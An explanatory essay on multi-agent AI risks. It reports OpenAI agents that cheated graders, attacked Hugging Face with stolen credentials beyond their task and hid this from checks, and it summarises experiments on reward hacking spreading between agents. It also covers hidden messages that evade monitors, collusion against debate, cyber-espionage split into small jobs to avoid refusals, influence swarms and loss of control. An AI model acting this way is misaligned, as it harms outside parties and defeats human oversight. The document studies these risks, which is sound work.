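| Exploring in the hope of finding something useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

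OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. According to the investigators, about 60 per cent of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators consider these two interests hard to separate, and they did not check the model's labels in detail. The labels also depend on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not be why they acted.

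Since only 25 of the 100 had an assignment or a place in a division of labour, most must have joined for other reasons, such as reading about the breakthrough. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part, though some perhaps only briefly. This is weak evidence of how a typical agent would behave, because at most about 6 per cent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started ever used the board, and those that did were mostly looking for ways to cheat already.

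Many of the attackers recognised that OpenAI had not authorised what they were doing. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, though one agent refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete any of Hugging Face's servers, but kept using the stolen credentials.

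A search of all 1,300 or so transcripts found that between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it. They had no user to talk to, but they did not look for another way to reach a human. A few treated the board as the proper authority, and one asked it to contain a leaked key. Agents also tried to disguise their conduct, mostly from automated checks, although CBS News describes them as hiding their tracks from human researchers.

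### Swarm, hierarchy or tribe?

Two features of the incident fit the strict meaning of "swarm". The agents communicated through traces in a shared environment, and recruitment reinforced itself, as it does on an ant trail. Each success that an agent posted drew in others, who then posted successes of their own. Participation in the attack rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent within hours. Unlike ants, these agents could read the whole board and argue about their plans.

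The assignments, recruiters and lanes were hierarchical, but there was no single chain of command, as there would be in a strict hierarchy. Several coordinators worked side by side, and no one had appointed them. Activity dropped sharply when they disappeared on 12 July, but so many ordinary members stopped at the same time that either loss could have caused the drop. It is therefore unclear how much the attack depended on the coordinators.

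Morris, a psychologist who studies how groups form norms and trust, argues for calling the agents a "tribe". He describes three human instincts that together produce culture: people copy their peers, which creates norms; they emulate members they admire, which creates ideals and a willingness to sacrifice; and they preserve the ways of the past, which creates institutions that outlast individuals. He sees all three on the board, in commands such as HOLD, in the risky experiments and in the proofs of identity. He argues that a swarm has none of these instincts, so calling the agents one underestimates what they can do.

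This account fits the spread of mailboxes and the founder's handover better than "swarm" does. It is less convincing about how the behaviour arose. Morris writes that it emerged spontaneously and in the same steps as in human evolution. But OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and copying, sacrifice and the passing on of knowledge all appeared within about a day rather than one after another. He also attributes the proofs of identity to impersonators, although the impersonation the investigators documented was accidental. His distinction between swarms and tribes is also loose, since he counts Anthropic's research team as a swarm even though it has a coordinator.

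The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further, in a widely shared post about three successive secret "AI civilizations" at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sides with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but called Patel's summary "dangerously misleading" because of its language. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) explains the objection that "civilization" invites readers to imagine motives and a society before anyone has established that they exist. Patel replied that he saw no value in refusing to use the language of intention. He has a point about words like "plan" and "assign", which describe what the agents did and help to predict what they would do next. "Civilization" doesn't help in this way, and it exaggerates what the agents produced, which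 was a few months of notes about cheating in tests.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, rejects even the words "cheating" and "hacking". He argues that OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly, and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He is right that OpenAI's security was poor, as the alarm in June showed. But what the agents did was still cheating and hacking, and they wrote in their own reasoning that they were going beyond their task.

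"Tribe" and "civilization" also wrongly suggest that the group kept its culture alive through its own traditions. OpenAI erased the first board's messages on 6 July, and within three days agents had built a new, larger board without any notes from the old one. The model's trained tendency to look for other agents and work with them survived, because every new copy started with it.

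## How groups of agents come to do what no one asked of them

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already looking for ways to cheat when they found one another, so better-behaved agents would probably have done less harm. But a group of well-behaved agents can still go wrong. Agents that follow the rules when a developer tests them alone may copy a bad example when they work together, or combine sensible opinions into a decision that most of them reject. Agents that serve different owners can also harm outsiders by doing their jobs well.

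### Imitation

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before it began. Every agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. For example, if the task is to add up a list of numbers, the faulty test might expect 2 + 3 to equal 6. An honest agent submits a correct program, which fails that test, or stops and reports the fault. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 6 whenever the list contains 2 and 3. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means passing by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The instructions explicitly forbade it.

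When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating program labelled "accepted", 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and there were no earlier cheats to imitate. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 when the sentence was removed. The sentence was true and didn't encourage cheating, but many agents seem to have taken it as permission.

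Agents may also treat an accepted cheat as permission, or it may simply show them how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. There is evidence for both. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label clearly mattered, but copying remained common. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Agents also copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate and in 72 of 84 when it presented the cheat as their own earlier attempt, so the presence of a teammate added fairly little to the effect of seeing a method that worked.

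Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, unlabelled. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

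The planted cheater can't have caused all of this cheating. In the first of these rounds, only its six neighbours had seen its code, and they made up about 3 per cent of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. Some of the others may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended heavily on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the networks cheated.

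Cheating can be modelled roughly as an infection. If a cheater has six neighbours and each copies it with probability p, it produces 6p new cheaters on average, so cheating grows if p is above 1/6, or about 17 per cent. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one of their six teammates had done so, which would mean 4.6 new cheaters for each existing one. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, only 12 of 80 cheated, which would mean 0.9 new cheaters for each existing one, so the cheating would tend to die out. But if 1,000 agents all read the same message board, cheating spreads if more than one reader in a thousand copies it, which makes a shared board much more dangerous than a network of neighbours.

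Warnings worked far less well when a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. Despite the warning, 82 per cent of agents then cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

It is hard to know how far these results generalise. All the tasks were programming puzzles that an agent could not honestly pass, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 16,000 of the 20,000 agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every other OpenAI model in the study and two small open models showed the same pattern, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

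The habit of cheating carried over to new problems mainly when the same agent continued. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

Special-casing a broken test is also a mild offence, and Vaid did not test whether agents would copy a theft as readily. However, some of the July agents mentioned their peers' behaviour as a reason to keep attacking another company.

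### Aggregation

A group can reach a decision that most of its members oppose, even if no agent cheats or copies another. Suppose three agents decide whether a bank should freeze a customer's account. The bank freezes an account if recent payments were fraudulent and the customer made them. Agent A believes both conditions are met. Agent B thinks a thief made the payments with a stolen card, and agent C thinks the customer made them legitimately.

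| | Were the payments fraudulent? | Did the customer make them? | Freeze the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent applies the policy correctly to what it believes. If a program counts their votes on the last question, the account stays open. If it counts their votes on the first two questions and then applies the policy, it freezes the account, although two of the three agents think it shouldn't. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Both procedures are reasonable, and a designer might choose one without realising that the choice can change the outcome.

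If three agents answered the first two questions by tossing coins, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 per cent. It can be much more common in large groups. If 60 per cent of a thousand agents say yes to each question, and each agent's two answers are independent, only about 36 per cent say yes to both, so the dilemma is almost certain. It is rarer among copies of one model that see the same evidence, because they will mostly agree. It is more likely when each agent has looked at different evidence, which is often the reason for using several agents.

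In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that majority voting is one of many rules that can produce inconsistent group judgements. The result covers every rule that works for any consistent opinions the members may hold, gives every member equal weight, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up, for example by sometimes adopting a conclusion that most members reject.

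Combining opinions also often improves them. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), List describes a study of multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland. Nicholas Miller created an "aggregate student" who always gave the most common answer in the class, and this student scored much better than the average real student. Here too, knowing how each member performed was not enough to predict how the group would perform.

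### When a group counts as one agent

List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. List told Franklin and Rachman that, to be an agent, a group must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public square may form patterns, but it has no goals. A company meets all three conditions because it keeps accounts, sets targets and has staff to carry out its plans.

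Treating a company as an agent is also useful in practice, because the company can then be held liable and pay compensation for harm that nobody can trace to a particular manager or employee. List points out that a group of AI agents could leave a similar gap in responsibility, but that it is less clear how to punish such a group, since it may not have assets to take away as a company does.

These conditions don't give us a way to tell whether a group has goals. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. An observer models the group as a single agent with a goal, then checks whether this simpler model predicts what the group does, including how its behaviour changes when somebody alters the members' circumstances or preferences. A team that always does the same thing might be pursuing a goal or following a routine, and an observer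 can tell which only by seeing how the team responds to a change.

In simplified notation, the test is

P(τ(V) | y) = P(V* | ω(y)).

V is everything the members do, and τ condenses it into the group's behaviour. V* is the behaviour of the imagined single agent. A change to the members is y, and ω(y) is the matching change to the single agent. The group passes if the two sides are equal for every change that has a match. Any object counts as pursuing a goal that is satisfied whatever happens, so Jørgensen and colleagues also require the agent's behaviour to change in at least some circumstances.

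They apply the test to a common design for learning programs with two parts, an "actor" and a "critic". The critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but if the reward for an action rises, the critic's prediction rises too and the actor switches to that action. The researchers prove that the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that maximises reward, so the pair has a goal that neither part has.

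The same researchers simulated 1,000 citizens divided among five countries. Each citizen benefited from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffered from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. They compared their errors with those of a baseline that assumed no change.

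- When each country chose the level with the greatest total benefit for its citizens, the errors were 95 per cent smaller than the baseline's.
- When each country used the median of its citizens' votes, they were 89 per cent smaller.
- When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, they were 9 per cent larger.

The citizens were the same throughout, so whether a country behaved like one agent depended on its voting rule. The mathematics guarantees that the single-agent model fits that rule, so the 95 per cent figure is unsurprising. The random rule is also a slightly odd case, because a country pursues a clear goal under any one dictator, but the goal changes with the next dictator.

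By the same reasoning, a developer could turn a loose collection of AI agents into something with its own goal just by changing how it combines their outputs. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the test to language-model agents but have not yet done so. A developer could rerun its own team of agents under many altered conditions, but agents that belong to different companies and meet only online would be much harder to test.

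### Competition and collusion

Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which is cooperation that people don't want. Conflict covers any case, hostile or not, in which agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. More capable agents should have less trouble with miscoordination because they can communicate better, but Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

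Sellers can collude without a secret agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, earning 500 euros each. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents and takes all the customers, it earns 800 euros a day. Once the other matches the cut, they earn 400 each. If the rival takes a week to respond, the first station gains 2,100 euros, enough to make up for three weeks at the lower margin. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the first station gains only 12.50 euros and loses that to the lower margin over the next three hours. Pricing software that experiments and repeats whatever earns the most will therefore learn not to cut prices.

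Something like this seems to have happened in Germany, where many petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in markets with any competition. If the margin starts at 10 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase adds 1.40 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The evidence is indirect, because we can't tell from high margins what the software had learned. But if the software was colluding tacitly, we would expect a larger effect in markets with only two competitors, since one rival is easier to follow than several. Each station's software was also making money, which is presumably what its owner wanted.

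Language models can collude in ways that pricing software can't, because they can hide messages in ordinary text. In experiments by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-2 could not do it, but GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time. These are old models, and their successors may well be better at hiding messages and at detecting them. Such collusion matters for safety because developers often use one AI system to check another. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides so that each exposes the other's mistakes. Jørgensen and colleagues note that debate's guarantees could fail if the two models act as a single agent with a different aim.

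Interactions between programs can also go wrong without cooperation or a shared goal. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and contributed to a 15-minute fall in American share prices that cost about a trillion dollars.

### When restraint is a disadvantage

Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for the user but bad for everyone else. If many assistants do this, one that books only a single table may find none left, which gives its user a reason to switch to an assistant that books them all.

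This is central to Bariach and Law's argument about "unruly swarms", populations of agents whose joint behaviour nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately. The fishing captains in their example lose a day's catch if they heed the warning about whales. People have norms, reputations and laws that make such restraint worthwhile at least some of the time. Bariach and Law think AI agents largely lack these, and compare their situation to Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", in which nobody can rely on anyone else to keep the peace. A company's well-trained agents will still meet others that are careless, badly trained or deliberately harmful.

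A few greedy agents can do a lot of damage when a resource is limited. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and the fish left at the end of each month double by the next, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, they can continue forever. If one of them takes 20, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tonnes to 80 and then to 40. The agents take 60 tonnes a month between them, so they empty the lake in the third month. The greedy agent still catches about twice as much as any of the others, but after six months it has caught less than if it had kept to 10 tonnes a month.

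Language models have performed poorly in tests of this kind. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

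Restraint is a disadvantage only if misbehaviour is profitable. If a forbidden catch is worth 1,000 euros and the fine is 5,000, ignoring the warning loses money on average once the chance of getting caught is above 20 per cent. Some agents already face such penalties, because their owners can lose accounts or end up in court. Agents are harder to deter if they can change their names or if nobody knows who owns them. Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential, but say it isn't enough.

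### Are these ordinary failures of training?

A commenter on the forum post *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that group dynamics did not cause the Hugging Face attack. In the commenter's view, each agent cared more about reaching its goal than obeying the law, so the solution is to train individual agents better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* partly supports this view, suggesting that the message board may have helped agents justify what they were already doing.

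Vaid's results also give the objection some support. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted every bad example, and one sentence in the instructions accounted for most of the OpenAI model's early cheating. A developer could correct both that sentence and a model's training.

But the developer would first have to notice the problem. The model cheated 7 per cent of the time alone and 94 per cent of the time in a team, with the same weights and the same rule against cheating. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes an agent as a program that repeatedly prompts a language model, adding the results of earlier steps each time. Whatever an agent reads from its teammates becomes part of its next prompt, which explains why working in a team can change its behaviour. Vaid therefore recommends testing models while they can see other agents' graded work.

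Better training helps less against failures in which no agent misbehaves. The three agents at the bank all followed the policy, and each petrol station's software served its owner. The bank can choose a better voting rule, but neither station's owner controls the other's software or has any reason to want lower margins. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that asking whether a single model behaves well is "the wrong size" of question once agents from different owners regularly deal with one another. Anthropic, which trains such models, thinks agents could interact with one another more than people do before anyone understands what makes those interactions go well.

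## How a society of agents could harm human society

People can use a society of agents as a weapon, and spies, criminals and propagandists already have. Agents can also do harm that nobody directed, either by attacking somebody, as in July, or by gradually taking over so much work that people lose their influence. Governments can threaten a spy or a criminal with punishment, but there may be nobody to threaten when the harm is a side effect.

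### Cyberattack

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that attackers were using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets, and their software had Claude split each attack into small jobs for other Claude agents, such as surveying a network or sorting stolen data. The agents did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but people approved the important steps, including moving from surveying a network to breaking into it.

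This arrangement saved the attackers a lot of time. In one example, agents worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the next step. At the midpoints of those ranges (150 and 6 minutes), one person could keep about 25 jobs going at once. Dividing the work also concealed its purpose from the agents, which would have had more reason to refuse if they had seen the whole plan. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and each agent saw only a job that looked legitimate by itself.

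Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so people had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it is probably temporary, because a computer can test a login as easily as a person can.

The method spread within a year, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted it. One group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its lead agent divided work among many subagents, and its research on network equipment found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, broke into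 at least 14 of 42 targets, which included political parties and news organisations. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on nine Mexican government agencies that exposed about 400 million records. The attacker gave tasks to Claude and an OpenAI model and left them to work out the steps.

None of the attacks in Anthropic's 2026 account depended on a technique new to defenders, but the labour had become cheaper. Suppose that an attack on a dental practice earns a criminal 500 dollars on average. The attack isn't worth attempting if the skilled work costs 2,000 dollars, but it is if agents can do the work for 50. Cheap agents therefore endanger small organisations that used to be safe because attacking them was unprofitable.

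People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so the amount of work agents do is a poor measure of the damage. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and it picked these cases because they were unusual.

More than 100 companies signed an open letter about the danger on 27 August 2026, according to *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026). In the letter, published on OpenAI's website as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the companies warn of a "limited window" to prepare. They expect AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and name hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. They hope defenders can use the new models to repair old weaknesses before attackers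 exploit them.

The signatories don't say how long the window is or how they estimated it. Many of them sell the models and security tools they urge others to adopt. Even so, the spread of agent-run attacks between 2025 and 2026 supports the direction of their forecast, if not its speed.

For cyberattacks to threaten a whole society, agents would have to disable many essential services at once and keep them down faster than people could restore them. Shared software makes this easier to imagine. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. But the large cases so far have involved theft and extortion. The closest to physical disruption was a case in which criminals broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

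### Manipulation of opinion

Agents could also harm a society by misleading its citizens about what other citizens think. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm by five properties. Its agents have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Such a group need not be a swarm in the biologist's sense, because it may have a commander, such as one person who sets the goals for thousands of invented people.

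Suppose that 100 residents of a town discuss a proposed tram line online, and 60 of them support it. Fifty agents then join the discussion and oppose it. Now 90 of the 150 participants are against the tram, so opposition has risen from 40 to 60 per cent without any resident changing their mind. Some residents may then turn against the tram, because people are often influenced by what their neighbours seem to think.

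Older networks of fake accounts could do this too, but they tended to post the same words at the same times, so they were easier to detect. An AI agent posing as a shopkeeper can complain about parking while another, posing as a pensioner, complains about noise, and both can remember what they wrote last month. The agents can also try many arguments and share the ones that people repeat. Schroeder and colleagues add that crowds judge well only when their members judge independently. Fifty agents following one person's instructions contribute only one opinion, though they appear to offer fifty independent ones.

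Much of this is still a forecast. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The table draws on both papers.

| Ability | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Changing people's minds with AI-written text | Language models have shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments |
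| Producing more propaganda | One state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility |
| Playing invented people cheaply | Small models on ordinary computers can write short political posts in character, but nobody has tested them in a real coordinated campaign |
| Running thousands of invented people with little oversight | Forecast, based on progress in the components |
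| Changing a country's norms or the result of an election | Forecast, and dependent on how platforms and governments respond |

Past influence operations give reason to doubt that AI agents would easily sway public opinion. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to try to influence Americans. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that the need for human labour limited such campaigns, a limit that AI could remove. But the figures fit equally well with the explanation that most people never saw the posts and those who did were hard to persuade, and reducing the labour of writing posts would not change either of these things.

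Anthropic's more recent cases support the same conclusion. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and more than 300 fake accounts promoted them. Few real readers responded. Anthropic often catches these operations while they are still being built, so some might have found an audience later. But the operations that reached many people had radio or television stations to carry their material. In the Central African Republic, for instance, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for a local radio station, and other news outlets repeated it.

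Radio was the most widely used source of news in a survey of 38 African countries cited by Schroeder and colleagues. They also cite an estimate that 36 per cent of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Low internet use limits how many people a group of agents could reach directly, but the people who are online include journalists, officials and teachers, whose posts supply material for radio programmes. A listener who hears a false claim on the radio has no account to inspect and may not know that the claim began online.

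The same paper compares two countries at war. In Mali, many domestic and foreign groups compete to shape opinion, and few institutions filter what they publish. In Ethiopia, the state is better able to organise online campaigns. Agents could therefore help rebels and outsiders in Mali and the government in Ethiopia. In both countries, Schroeder and colleagues expect people and AI to work together before fully autonomous groups of agents appear, because people supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms.

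A campaign can do harm without persuading anyone. Citizens who learn that many posts come from machines may stop trusting posts by real people and dismiss a genuine protest as fake. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers might even welcome exposure for this reason. But the same suspicion could lead readers back to newspapers and broadcasters that are accountable for what they publish.

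### Growing dependence

People could also lose control of their society without AI agents attacking or deceiving them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen as businesses, governments and individuals each make sensible decisions to rely on AI. Their argument can be condensed to four premises.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting, buying and striking, and partly because they need people's work.
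2. Competition will push organisations to replace people with AI in almost every kind of work, including making decisions.
3. When these systems need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to steer them.
4. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one makes it harder to correct the others.

The conclusion is that people could permanently lose the ability to direct resources or influence events, even if no agent ever sought power.

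Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the first premise with coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas provide it because customers pay, and customers can pay mainly because they do useful work themselves. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and pay for work has accounted for about 60 per cent of income for over a century. If agents did most of the work, most of the money would go to whoever owned or controlled them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would likewise depend less on its citizens.

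People might not feel poor while this happened. Suppose pay for human work starts at 60 per cent of an economy and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the whole economy grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years, that pay has risen by almost half, but its share of the economy has fallen to about 13 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, agents or their owners outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

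Large organised groups make the second premise plausible. A single agent that drafts letters makes a clerk more productive, but a group that can run a whole department leaves no job for the clerk to move to. Once many firms use such groups, agents from different firms negotiate with each other, and a firm that makes its agents wait for a person's approval is slower than its rivals. So far, companies have handed over much narrower decisions, such as product recommendations and some share trading.

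The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people will not resist effectively. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change laws. They can act on an expectation before it comes true, as depositors do when they withdraw their money after hearing that a bank may fail. Workers who expect agents to replace them could therefore demand limits while employers still need their labour.

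Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies that profit from AI will have more money to influence laws and public opinion, so the resistance may lose. A country that restricts agents may also fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička shows that the outcome is open, but doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives.

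Resistance also takes time to organise. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ people, machines or both, describes two ways in which AI could displace workers. If firms mix people and machines, they reduce the human share gradually. If some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the human firms at once. Suppose that human firms make a product for 100 euros and machine firms make it for 101. Hardly anyone in the human firms has lost a job yet, but if the machine firms' cost falls to 99, the human firms lose their customers. Contracts, habits and laws would slow this down in practice, but workers would still have had the most bargaining power before the shift began, when they felt least threatened.

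*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions, the paper argues, because companies build many kinds, base new ones on old ones and copy the successful ones most. Hendrycks also argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and that competition between companies and between armies will weaken the influence of designers who care about safety.

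"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent has any intentions. Hendrycks compares an agent with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second has more options, so in a competitive market it will sometimes earn more. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents follow the second rule and that companies copy them 10 per cent more often than the others in each round of updates. After 48 rounds, about half of all agents will follow it. With weekly updates, this takes less than a year.

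This calculation depends on companies preferring the rule-breakers. If customers stopped using agents that broke the law, and companies therefore copied those agents 10 per cent less often instead of 10 per cent more often, they would almost disappear over the same 48 rounds. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that the evolution of AI so far looks more like the breeding of domestic animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders select for traits they want, such as docility, so the tamest animals on a farm may be the ones that reproduce most. Designers can also borrow improvements from competitors or start afresh, while natural selection mostly makes small changes to what a parent passes on.

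People can only select AI agents for traits they notice. Hendrycks points out that an agent can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. OpenAI did not want its agents to build secret message boards, but its training sometimes rewarded them for improvising ways to communicate, and they later used those skills to organise an attack. Human selection therefore gives only weak protection against faults that improve the measured results, although it works well against faults that people can see.

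Boudry and Friederich accept that agents would be very dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. The July agents were far from this, since they ran on OpenAI's computers and could not build their own successors. Boudry continues the dispute in *What Does AI Want?*, which answers three biologists and AI scholars who defended the worry about evolution in a paper on "Evolvable AI". Both sides could agree to watch for agents that obtain their own computing power and decide for themselves which agents to copy.

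### Collective superintelligence and loss of control

The most extreme fear is that a group of agents becomes more capable than the people in charge of it, who then cannot stop or redirect it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the first step towards this in its patchwork AGI hypothesis, which is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of narrower agents that find one another, delegate tasks and pool their skills. The paper defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that people can routinely perform.

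To produce a financial report, for example, a coordinator can combine the work of agents that find company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends. Standard ways for agents to communicate make such cooperation easier. Companies also have a financial reason to use it, because they won't pay for the most capable model if a cheap specialist is good enough.

Tomašev and colleagues chose a favourable example. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, adding a coordinator helped with financial analysis but hurt performance in Minecraft. A patchwork would have to do well on both kinds of task to count as general. Single agents have also improved much since 2025, when most could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. If this continues, one agent may become general before any patchwork does.

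The hypothesis matters for safety even if it is wrong about the order, because companies test single models and not the networks that agents form. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such a network might become general gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. They would consider it general if it routinely solved tasks in many fields that no member could solve alone. The 10,000 agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem may have met this standard in mathematics, but nobody has shown a group meeting it across many fields.

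A patchwork of agents could also include people. If agents set the goals and hired human experts or labourers for jobs they couldn't do, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as general in a weaker sense. This makes agents' inability to do physical work themselves less reassuring, especially since people who accept delivery jobs online rarely ask what the customer is planning.

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. One of their four paths to it is a well-organised group of agents, each as capable as a person. Such a group could communicate very quickly, and its leader could speak to every member directly, which no chief executive of a large company can do.

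The group's size would depend on computing power. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If that rate continued for ten years, effective computing power would grow 10 billion times. For every copy of today's models that can run now, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people alive. They don't assume that the trends will last that long, because money, energy and chip factories are limited.

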